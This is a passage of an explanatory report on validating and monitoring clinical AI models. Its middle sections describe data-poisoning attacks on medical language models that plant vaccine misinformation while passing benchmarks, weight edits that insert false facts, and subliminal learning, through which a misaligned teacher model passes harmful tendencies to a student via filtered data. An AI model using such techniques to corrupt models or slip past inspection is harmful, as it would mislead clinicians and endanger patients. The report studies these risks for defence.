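If the data do not determine which solution a network finds, the developer can try to determine it by changing what training rewards. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, did this with health records from four hospital systems, using three for training and one for testing. Their network turns each patient's record into an internal summary. A second network predicts the hospital system from that summary, and training rewards the first network for predicting the patient's outcome correctly and for making the second network's predictions wrong. Training also penalizes the first network if the best formula for turning summaries into outcome predictions differs between hospital systems.

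| Training | AUROC at the training hospitals | AUROC at the fourth hospital | Calibration error at the fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 |
| With both penalties | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 |

Calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk among patients with similar predictions, fell by 29%. AUROC at the fourth hospital rose by 0.023, which halved the drop from moving the model there. Each penalty helped on its own, and using both helped most. Pretraining the same network on masked records, a popular way to use larger datasets, gave slightly worse results at the fourth hospital than standard training.

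These results are good but thinly reported. Zhang and Li do not name the hospital systems, say how many patients they had, or give confidence intervals. They predicted death, readmission and deterioration but report a single set of figures for all three. They also held out only one hospital, when they could have held out each of the four in turn. They do not report repeating the training with different random seeds, and D'Amour and colleagues' work makes it hard to rule out that some of the 0.023 gain came from the choice of seed.

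The method also assumes that hospital practice affects what appears in the record but not the outcome. This is roughly reasonable for death during a hospital stay but doubtful for readmission, which depends on how early a hospital sends people home.

Rockenschaub and colleagues had tried five other training methods with the same general aim, using named public data and leaving out each collection in turn. None consistently beat ordinary training. One method raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Switzerland from 0.683 to 0.754, recovering half of the large loss there, but lowered it for the other three collections, by 0.15 for eICU. A developer would not have known in advance whether to expect a gain or a loss. The safest of the five methods was never significantly worse than ordinary training and was significantly better in two of twelve tests.

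Londschien and colleagues had more success with a simpler penalty. Ordinary training minimises the total squared error over all patients. Their method, anchor regression, adds a term for each hospital:

(γ − 1) × number of patients × (average error at that hospital)²

With γ = 1 the term disappears. A larger γ penalizes the model more for predicting too high on average in one hospital and too low in another, so the trained model relies less on relationships that vary between hospitals. For instance, drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere, but how strongly their use indicates that a patient is dying depends on how readily local doctors prescribe them. The researchers extended the method to decision trees and found that it improved performance on new databases, with the largest gains on the least similar ones.

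This supports the general idea better than Zhang and Li's result does, because it covers nine identified databases and the team published its code. In theory, though, the linear version protects only against the kinds of differences already present among the training hospitals, even if it can handle larger ones. It still needs varied data and a record of which hospital each patient came from, and an assessor can check for both. But the benefit also depends on the value of γ, which is not in the dataset.

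### Whether accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

The strongest evidence that a model's score on familiar data helps predict its performance elsewhere comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, mostly on ordinary photographs. For each task, the paper plotted every model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on data from a different source, and the points fell almost exactly on a line.

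On several standard collections of photographs, accuracy on familiar data explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy on new data. The figure was still 98% outside standard benchmarks, when models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 were tested on images from 2016 to 2018. This is encouraging evidence that the pattern can hold in later years, though buildings and fields change less abruptly than billing codes. Varying the amount of training data or the length of training changed a model's accuracy on both familiar and new data, but the relationship between the two stayed the same.

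Models that fall on the line can still be less accurate on new data than on the original data. The line is straight only after converting each accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Miller and colleagues proved that such a line arises in a simple mathematical setting, with a slope that depends on how much weaker or noisier the useful signal becomes. With a slope of 0.7, one of the values they simulated, a model that is 90% accurate on the original data is about 82% accurate on the new data, and one that is 95% accurate on the original data is about 88% accurate on the new data, so the better model remains more accurate.

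Their proof requires that the shift be unrelated to the particular model and that it change the correlations among the inputs only in overall scale. They tested the second condition by adding noise to photographs. Home accuracy explained 93% of the variation when the noise had the same correlations as the photographs, but only 44% when the noise was equally strong in every direction.

That condition often fails in hospitals, because protocols and equipment determine which inputs occur together. The study's only hospital task was also one of its clearest exceptions. Models were trained to detect breast cancer in images of tissue samples from several hospitals, and were then tested on samples from another hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Among models that were 95% accurate on samples from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than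 chance, to 95%.

The wide range remained when the researchers averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so differences between random seeds explain only part of it. Training on deliberately distorted copies of the images narrowed the range but did not remove it. A further experiment, on ordinary photographs, suggested that the test set may be a cause. When many test images were near-copies of each other, as neighbouring patches of one tissue slide can be, accuracy on images from the same source as the training data became a poorer guide to accuracy on images from other sources. A test set of 30,000 patches from a few dozen slides may therefore be much less informative than its size suggests.

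The later intensive-care evidence suggests that the relation can also fail when models are flexible. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found that simple formulas transferred more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks, which often fitted patterns peculiar to one hospital. A flexible model's advantage at the hospital where it was trained may therefore shrink or vanish at another. In the pneumonia experiment with unequal prevalence, the relation reversed.

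In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues also compared models trained for the same task on the same data. A hospital choosing between two products is usually comparing models with different training data and different home tests. Of Rockenschaub and colleagues' four kidney-injury networks, the Amsterdam network had the highest AUROC at home and the largest drop elsewhere. A hospital therefore can't use the linear relationship in *Accuracy on the Line* to rank two vendors by their own published figures, though this result doesn't contradict that paper.

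### What two models with one certificate can differ in

A manufacturer can retrain its product on the same certified data with a new seed. The certificate would still apply to the new version, and the internal test results would very likely still hold. Yet the two versions could differ by more than a hospital would tolerate when used with a camera or laboratory protocol missing from the data. Products from two manufacturers that licensed the same dataset could differ further, because each manufacturer would also choose its own training objective.

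An assessor can test whether the training data and procedure determine a model's behavior at a new hospital by using the manufacturer's existing data, if they come from several hospitals. The manufacturer would leave out each hospital in turn, repeat the training with several seeds, and report the range of AUROC and calibration at the hospital left out. A narrow range would be decent evidence that the data and procedure together determine how the model behaves at hospitals of that kind. A wide range would mean that only tests of the exact version on sale are of much use. Neither result would show how the model would behave at a hospital unlike any in the data, as the Swiss hospital was for the kidney injury model, so a buyer there has to test the model on its own patients.

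## Language models trained on data that pass inspection

A company that builds a medical product on a large language model can rarely leave out part of the training data, retrain the model and measure the result, as the maker of a kidney-injury model can do with one hospital's data. A large language model is a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers offer these models to hospitals for drafting clinical notes and helping with triage, and the US Food and Drug Administration addressed such devices in a 2026 paper on generative AI. Much of what the model has learned about medicine comes from text the device maker did not choose.

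### A base model from another developer

Training a language model from scratch takes more data and computing power than most medical developers can obtain. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that many developers therefore start from an existing model. Some fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Others write instructions for it or connect it to documents it can look up. Developers can describe the data they added, but they have usually never seen the text the base model was trained on.

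Access to the training text would be of limited help because there is too much of it to read. A training set of 100 billion tokens contains roughly 75 billion words, which would take one person about 2,500 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

An assessor could read a random sample instead. Suppose one passage in 100,000 contains dangerous medical advice. A sample of 10,000 passages would miss all of it about nine times in ten. To have a 95% chance of finding even one such passage, the assessor would have to read about 300,000, which would take two and a half years of full-time work at a minute each. Knowing the topic of the bad advice greatly reduces the reading. If all of it concerns vaccines, and one passage in 1,000 is about vaccines, reading 300 of those passages gives the same 95% chance. But the assessor has to guess the topic first, and then recognise that the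 passage is false.

### Medical misinformation in one token per 100,000

Alber and colleagues (2025), at New York University, tested how a small amount of false text affects a model. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from an American patient-safety agency, describes their work as a simulated data-poisoning attack, in which researchers deliberately added false medical information to The Pile, a popular training dataset that includes respected medical sources such as PubMed.

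Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. One likely reason is that too few questions cover the poisoned topics to change the overall score much. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines, and a clean model answers 80% correctly. If a poisoned model gets three more vaccine questions wrong, its score falls to 79.7%, well within the test's margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The format may matter too. Goh and colleagues point out that the early benchmarks ask closed, exam-style questions, whereas a patient or doctor gets free text. They expect newer benchmarks, which test reasoning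 through a whole case, to expose a poisoned model more easily. That prediction is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

Poisoning during fine-tuning can be just as hard to detect. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about the same on three medical benchmarks after fine-tuning on poisoned medical examples as it had before.

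A larger training set does not necessarily protect a model from bad documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of bad documents needed to compromise a model stayed nearly the same as models and datasets grew, although the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. Data certification usually expresses measures such as accuracy and completeness as shares of the dataset, so a training set could be 99.999% accurate and still contain enough false text to change the model's answers.

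### Checking the answers against known facts

Alber and colleagues' defence was to check the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Software flags any statement in an answer that the graph does not support.

According to NYU Langone, the team's own hospital, this graph-based check caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation, in near-real time and on ordinary consumer hardware. About one harmful statement in twelve still got through. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which is lower than the 91.9% sensitivity, so the check also flagged a fair number of harmless statements. Somebody also has to keep the graph current, or the check will flag correct statements about a new drug.

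The check works on any model, whatever its training data, and regardless of whether a false statement came from an attacker, an outdated web page or the model's own invention. Invention by the model may be the most important of these sources. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports an argument by Dumit and others that invented statements are inherent to language models, because the models generate plausible sequences of words without verifying them. If this is right, even a training set with no false sentences would not guarantee true answers. Developers can reduce the number of invented statements by changing the product rather than its training data, for example by making the model draw on approved documents.

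Better inspection, by people or by software, would help against false statements about vaccines, but not against any text that could change a model's behaviour despite having nothing wrong in it.

### Number sequences that pass on a preference

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even after references to the trait have been filtered out, and called this subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, and had it write unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait from this text, fine-tuned a second model, the student, on what remained, and asked the student about its favourite animal.

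Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the published paper, reports that GPT-4.1 students trained on a teacher's numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not create the preference by itself. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

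Another teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but the student still began to give harmful answers.

The most important control used a different model as the student. The trait passed mainly between copies of the same model, such as from one GPT-4.1 to another. If the numbers had contained a message about owls that any model could learn to decode, a different model should have been able to pick it up too.

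### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explained this with a proof about how networks learn, which a model with two weights, a and b, can illustrate. Suppose the model's preference for owls is a + b, and the numbers it writes depend on 3a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both weights by 0.1, which raises its preference for owls by 0.2 and 3a + b by 0.4.

The student starts from the same weights and is trained only on the numbers. Training raises its number output by 0.4 by changing each weight in proportion to that weight's influence on the numbers, so a rises by 0.12 and b by 0.04. The student's preference for owls therefore rises by 0.16, four-fifths of the teacher's change, although nothing in its training data concerned owls.

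The direction of the change does not depend on the figures chosen. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let J be a matrix of each weight's influence on the unrelated output. The student's first small step is then proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. A student with the same start therefore never begins by moving away from the teacher.

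In a real network, each weight's influence depends on all the other weights, so a student that starts with different weights has a different J. Suppose its number output depends on 3a − 4b. Training it to raise that output by 0.4 would raise a by 0.048 and lower b by 0.064, which would slightly reduce its preference for owls.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version of the experiment without language. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, but its network also has spare outputs with no task. A student from the same starting network learns only to copy those spare outputs when both networks receive random noise. The student picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits, even though its training set contains no digits or labels and an inspector would find only noise in it.

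### Replications and disputes in 2026

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect but found it fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses less computing power by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their main tests on Qwen, an open model, the effect was strongest when the addition was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1, another open model.

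The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. An unaltered Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. At one LoRA setting, a student of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% without it. Nief and colleagues take this as evidence that the channel is unstable. That instability is less reassuring for a medical product that runs with the same system prompt in training and in use, because an evaluator who tested it without that prompt might miss the effect.

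In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) challenge both the LoRA explanation and the claim that teacher and student need a shared starting point. They produced the effect while training all the weights of Pythia, a family of small open models. They also varied what teacher and student had in common. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference for the target animal than every comparison student, and the median rise in those students' probability of naming it.

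| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students above every comparison | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore does not require the teacher and student to start from the same model, but it was usually slight when they did not. In rare cases it was large, and one student in the bottom row gained 61 points. The strongest transfers between different models often came after prolonged training that also damaged the student's command of language, and a commercial developer would probably notice that damage.

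Tang and colleagues found less protection in a second method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. The teacher's preferences passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. An assessor who asked for the training text would receive the student's writing, because the teacher influences the student only through the probabilities.

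Scrambling the data is an unreliable defence. Shuffling the numbers sharply reduced the effect in a small version of GPT-4.1. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia and 5% to 36% remained in another family of models.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the trait corresponds to a single direction in the teacher model's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher generated data eliminated nearly all of the effect. This could become a useful safeguard, but it requires access to the teacher and some idea of which trait to remove.

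### How far this applies to medical products

Suppose a company asks a large model to write 50,000 practice discharge summaries, has doctors approve every one, and uses them to fine-tune a smaller model. If the large model tends to play down chest pain in women, the subliminal-learning results suggest the smaller model could inherit that tendency even though every summary is correct. The risk is greater if both models come from the same starting model.

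Nobody has shown this happening in a clinical model. Most of the experiments on subliminal learning concern favourite animals and trees, and Cloud and colleagues say it is unclear how more complex traits would be transmitted. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the effect to models that interpret images and to preferences for facial attributes, but these preferences are still very different from clinical judgements.

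The evidence on poisoning is similarly limited. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describe eight ways poisoning might affect hospitals and label them projections, "not documented incidents". *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that retrieve documents or act on their own, malicious instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

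These experiments show that a dataset can pass a content check and still change a model in an unwanted way, but they don't show how often this happens in products that doctors use.

### Records of where data and models came from

A supporter of data certification can reply that it should cover where the data came from and how developers filtered them, rather than their content. Goh and colleagues want developers to document both, and compare this to drug manufacturers' duty to disclose the origin of their ingredients. They want the same documentation for the model, including every modification since its release.

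Provenance records can include facts that the text does not reveal. To check for subliminal learning, an assessor needs to know which model wrote the training data and whether that model and the student share a starting model. A record could contain both facts. Provenance can also help reviewers decide where to look for misinformation. In The Pile, 27.4% of medical concepts came from unmoderated web sources, so a reviewer could start there. If a developer later discovers a fault in a teacher model, the records would show which products learned from it.

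A record of the model itself can help detect tampering that leaves the training data unchanged. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, without degrading its performance on other tasks. A certificate for the original dataset would still have been accurate. A hospital that could compare its copy of the model with the developer's original would at least discover that someone had altered it.

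No study has yet tested whether well-documented language models behave better in hospitals, so the case for provenance still rests on argument. A web page can be false even if its address is recorded perfectly. The record may also have to go back further than a device maker can trace. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues moved the statements of preference from the end to the start of each document in the teacher's training data. The teacher remained about as biased as before but passed on much less of the bias. Testing the teacher would not have revealed this difference, so an assessor would need the teacher's training data as well as its name.

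## What monitoring can detect, and how many cases it needs

A hospital that cannot inspect a model's training data can still monitor the model after deployment. It can compare this month's patients with earlier ones, track the model's scores, and check old predictions against patients' outcomes. Inputs and scores are available immediately, but outcomes may take months or years to arrive, which is why much of the research on monitoring is about how much a hospital can learn before it has them.

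### An early warning system for seven Toronto hospitals

Vallijah Subasri, Elham Dolatabadi and colleagues built a model that predicts which inpatients will die in hospital, to help staff decide whom to see first. York University's *New research finds specific learning strategies can enhance AI model effectiveness* (2025) describes the study, which used 143,049 patient encounters at seven large hospitals in the Toronto area. The records included laboratory results, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative details.

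The team's monitoring system compares the records a model receives in use with its training data, without needing outcome labels. It found significant shifts in patient demographics, hospital type, where patients had come from (such as a nursing home or another acute hospital), and important laboratory tests.

In the study, moving a model from community hospitals to academic ones damaged its predictions, but moving one in the opposite direction did not. Most measures of the difference between two groups of patients could not have detected this, because they give the same value in both directions.

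During the Covid-19 pandemic, the team updated the model with recent data whenever the monitoring system raised an alarm. These updates helped prevent harm from the shift and improved the model's performance over time. The team also found that models adapted to one type of hospital did better than a model trained on all the hospitals together.

Unlike the alarms, the updates required data on patient outcomes. Few predictions are as easy to check as death in hospital, because the hospital always records it and usually knows the outcome within weeks.

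### Comparing new patients with old ones

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of comparison on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. One network scored each X-ray for 14 findings, and another compressed each image into a short list of numbers. The researchers then compared sets of old and new X-rays using the compressed images, the 14 scores, or both.

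Their test used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a measure of how similar any two X-rays are, and its square is

average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same population, an old X-ray and a new one are on average as similar as two old ones, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, software can pool the two sets, split the pooled images at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a result at least as large.

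When Covid-19 reached Mississauga, the test raised an alarm after some delay. The model's average AUROC barely moved. This offers limited reassurance, because a model that scores 14 established findings can still rank them well even though it has no output for a new disease.

The test was also more sensitive to some changes in the patient mix than to others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in inpatients or patients over 65 only at 30%, and the researchers could not explain why. Sample size also mattered. When they raised the proportion of men, sets of 500 X-rays never came close to a significant result, and sets of 4,000 did so only after a 40% increase. A large radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

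A hospital that runs an independent test every week at the usual 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It will probably compare more than one thing each week, which raises that chance further.

Some checks are much simpler, such as having software count how often each input is missing or late. In Kopanitsa's four systems, that count tracked the loss of calibration better than any description of the patients did. Software should also check each patient's inputs as they arrive. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual shifts from anomalies, which are single inputs far outside anything in the training data, such as an unreadable image or an extreme laboratory result. The model may give that patient a wrong prediction with high confidence, and a comparison of monthly averages will not show it.

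Tracking the model's scores takes equally little effort, and it isn't triggered by changes that don't affect the model. Kore and colleagues found that tracking the 14 scores alone was nearly as sensitive as tracking scores and images together. In the Grampian breast screening data, a monthly count of the women the software would have recalled was enough to detect the upgrade to the X-ray machines.

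Products built on a language model that another company hosts need one more check, because the company can change the model without telling the hospital. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and 25.5% of its answers changed. GPT-4 is an old model, and some of the changes may have been random, but a hospital can run a similar test on its own product every month, using a fixed set of questions whose answers it already knows.

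### Two pathology laboratories with large shifts and different results

A hospital can use an alarm to detect changes in a model's inputs. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tests whether such an alarm also detects a decline in the model's performance.

They used PathGen-CLIP, a network trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text, to classify small patches of tissue as tumour or normal. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and two others, each with a different scanner, served as new sites. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each new site and measured how far each batch was from the reference, in multiples of the ordinary variation among reference batches.

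| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | about 25 times normal | about 25 times normal |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times normal | about 270 times normal |
| Change in AUROC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Any sensible alarm on the inputs would have gone off at both sites. The model had become close to useless for some purposes at site 4, but it worked slightly better than before at site 5, even though site 5 was further from the reference than site 4 by one measure and no nearer by the other. Switching off the model after every such alarm would have removed a good tool at site 5.

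The last row of the table is more helpful. It shows the model's confidence, measured as how far its probabilities lie from 50%, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many predictions moved towards 50% at site 4 and away from it at site 5. Guan and Zhou suggest using input alarms as an early warning and confidence as a sign of actual damage.

This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it effectively comes from two sites, because 20 batches from one laboratory share its scanner and stains. Confidence can also be misleading, since the network that had learned to rely on chest drains would probably have given a wrong answer with high confidence for a patient with a drain and a healthy lung.

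### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods also estimate the model's current accuracy. The simplest averages the model's confidence in its answers. If it gives its chosen answer a probability of 90% for 600 patients and 70% for another 400, its estimated accuracy is 82%. This works if answers given with 90% confidence are still right nine times in ten, but that may no longer be true.

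*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a tool called MOVAL, which uses labelled cases from the original source to correct the model's confidence separately for each diagnosis. The separate corrections matter because networks trained mostly on healthy patients tend to be overconfident about the common answer and underconfident about the rare one. They also allow MOVAL to estimate sensitivity, which is more useful than accuracy when a disease is rare, because a model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate if 1% of patients are ill. MOVAL cut the estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. However, Li and colleagues designed it mainly for changes in how machines acquire images, and it cannot detect that a disease has become more common or that a treatment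 has changed.

No method can avoid this sort of restriction. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, estimating accuracy on unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about the nature of the shift. To see why, suppose that 10% of patients in the original data had sepsis, and that an alert detected it with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The alert flagged 170 of every 1,000 patients then, and this year it flags 310.

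| Explanation for the extra alerts | Patients with sepsis, per 1,000 | Correct alerts, of 310 | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis is more common, and septic patients look the same as before (label shift) | 300 | 240 | 80% | 87% |
| More patients have the signs that trigger the alert, and an alert means the same as before (covariate shift) | 163 | 146 | 90% | 82% |

Both explanations fit the unlabelled records perfectly, but the PPV is 77% under one and 47% under the other. The hospital cannot tell which applies until it finds out how many flagged patients had sepsis.

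The data can also change because the feed has broken, even though the patients are the same. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied this outside medicine in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They separately simulated customers listening less and a software fault that recorded zero activity for half the customers. A method that reweights old labelled records to resemble the new ones estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01 when customers listened less. After the software fault, its estimate was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed. A method built for recording faults was off by 0.05 after the fault and 0.41 when customers listened less. When both changes happened at once, each method did worse than assuming no change.

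If the average number of recorded lactate tests at a hospital drops, the patients may be less ill, or the laboratory's computer may have stopped sending results. Someone has to call the laboratory to find out which.

### Control charts and recalibration

A monthly comparison can miss small changes that build up over many patients. Factories have long used control charts to detect such changes, and hospitals can apply them to a model's scores or errors. One type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, keeps a running total that rises when a patient's result fits a specified deterioration better than normal operation. Otherwise the total falls, but never below zero. Crossing a set limit triggers an alarm.

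Suppose an alert normally flags 10% of patients, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of an alert have doubled, which would mean flagging about 18%. Each patient changes the total by the logarithm of how much more likely their result is under the doubled odds than under the normal odds. A flagged patient adds ln(0.182/0.1), or 0.60, and an unflagged patient subtracts 0.10. At the normal rate, the total loses 0.03 per patient on average and keeps returning to zero. After the change, it gains 0.03 per patient on average, so with a limit of 4 the alarm typically sounds after about a hundred patients. A higher limit reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect a change.

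A chart of flagged patients can be kept without outcome data, but it shows only that the alert is firing more often. A calibration chart is more informative, though it requires outcomes. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco and the US Food and Drug Administration applied a calibration chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic when they left the model unaltered, but when they retrained it continually, the model adapted to the changes and stayed well calibrated.

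Retraining is often more than a hospital needs. If the model still ranks patients well, the hospital can recalibrate it by fitting two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Estimating two numbers takes far fewer cases than retraining a whole model, and if b is above zero, applying them doesn't change how patients are ranked. Full retraining also risks what Guan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on recent patients gets worse at recognising rare conditions or groups it used to handle.

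How often to recalibrate depends on the setting. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models that predicted death in hospital remained effective for more than a year before gradually declining. Annual recalibration might have been enough there, but it would be little help to a hospital that replaced its record system months before the next recalibration was due.

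### How many confirmed cases a hospital needs

Suppose a model detected 85% of cases when the hospital bought it, and the hospital wants to know if its sensitivity has fallen to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size. The standard formula for comparing one observed proportion with a known value, where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one, is

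n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80%. With 0.85 and 0.75, the formula gives 90.6, so the hospital needs 91 patients who have the condition.

The hospital also has to find these cases, including the ones the model missed. If 1% of patients have the condition, the hospital must follow up about 9,100 patients until it knows which of them had it. Following up only the flagged patients would take less work and would give the PPV, but it would not find the cases the model missed.

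| Sensitivity falls from 85% to | Confirmed cases needed | Patients followed up, at 1% prevalence | Patients followed up to check a group that makes up a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 75% | 91 | 9,100 | 91,000 |
| 80% | 342 | 34,200 | 342,000 |

A hospital that uses the model on 20,000 patients a year would need five and a half months to detect the ten-point fall. If an ethnic minority makes up a tenth of its patients and has the condition equally often, the hospital would need about four and a half years to detect the same fall in that group. For most of that time, the model could miss one in four of the group's cases without the hospital having enough data to show a fall.

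These figures are optimistic because the formula treats the original 85% as exactly known, when it is usually an estimate from a limited number of cases. If the hospital has to estimate both the old and the new sensitivity, it needs about 197 cases from each period. With an 80% chance of noticing a real fall in sensitivity, the hospital still misses one in five at that point.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group for an external validation, which is in the same range. Smaller samples can make a sound model look faulty. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows this with 100 random samples of 100 patients each, with about 43 outcomes per sample, from a population in which a Covid-19 model was perfectly calibrated. The samples' calibration curves scattered widely around the correct line, so a hospital with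 one such sample could easily have adjusted a model that needed no correction.

Detecting a large deterioration takes only 25 cases, so even modest monitoring can catch severe failures. Calibration uses every patient's predicted risk, so it can reveal some problems sooner than a count of missed cases. Kore and colleagues found that some shifts changed average scores across all 14 findings by less than 3% but changed the scores for individual findings more, which is a reason to monitor each finding separately if there are enough cases.

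### Waiting for the outcome

Label delay is the time between making a prediction and learning the true outcome. It adds to the time needed to collect enough patients. In the example with 20,000 patients a year, if sensitivity fell on 1 January and the outcome took 30 days to appear, the hospital would have its 91 cases in mid-July.

For some models, the main problem is the wait for outcomes. The Swedish breast screening trial followed women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. QRISK3, a British model, predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, so nobody can fully check this year's predictions until 2036.

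Early labels can also make a model's sensitivity look higher than it is. A patient whose scan the model flags has a biopsy within days, whereas a patient whose cancer it missed may return a year later, so nearly all the cases confirmed in the first months are ones the model caught. A hospital should therefore compare groups of patients only after the same length of follow-up.

Many radiology departments could shorten the wait for labels by using software to extract diagnoses from written reports. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect this software too, so the measure of the model's accuracy can change along with the model.

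### When a good alert looks wrong

Even prompt and accurate outcome data can make a correct prediction look wrong if staff act on the alerts, as they may have done with two of Kopanitsa's systems. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of dangerous deterioration. If doctors treat all of them and treatment halves the risk, 20 deteriorate instead of the predicted 40.

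The harm comes if the hospital then retrains the model on these records. The new version predicts a 20% risk for such patients. If doctors treat only patients above 30%, the next 100 such patients go untreated, and 40 of them deteriorate.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about QRISK3. A high score leads a doctor to prescribe statins, which prevent heart attacks. A model retrained on the results would then underestimate the risk of similar patients, and the error would be larger if the original model and the treatment were better.

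Looking only at patients whom doctors did not treat avoids the effect of treatment on outcomes, but these patients are not representative. Most have low scores, and those with high scores are unusual, since a doctor who does not act on a 40% risk may have seen something reassuring at the bedside. Feng and colleagues explain that an AUROC from untreated patients is therefore biased and can change simply because doctors come to trust the alert more.

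### Causal adjustment

Feng and colleagues proved that a hospital can still use untreated patients to monitor calibration if it compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds. The first is that, among such patients, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment, after accounting for the other recorded data. The second, weaker condition allows doctors to use information missing from the record, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% have always had the outcome, because doctors select the sicker ones for treatment. If that rate rises to 45% while the bias stays constant, calibration has changed, even though neither 30% nor 45% is the true risk of all patients with that prediction.

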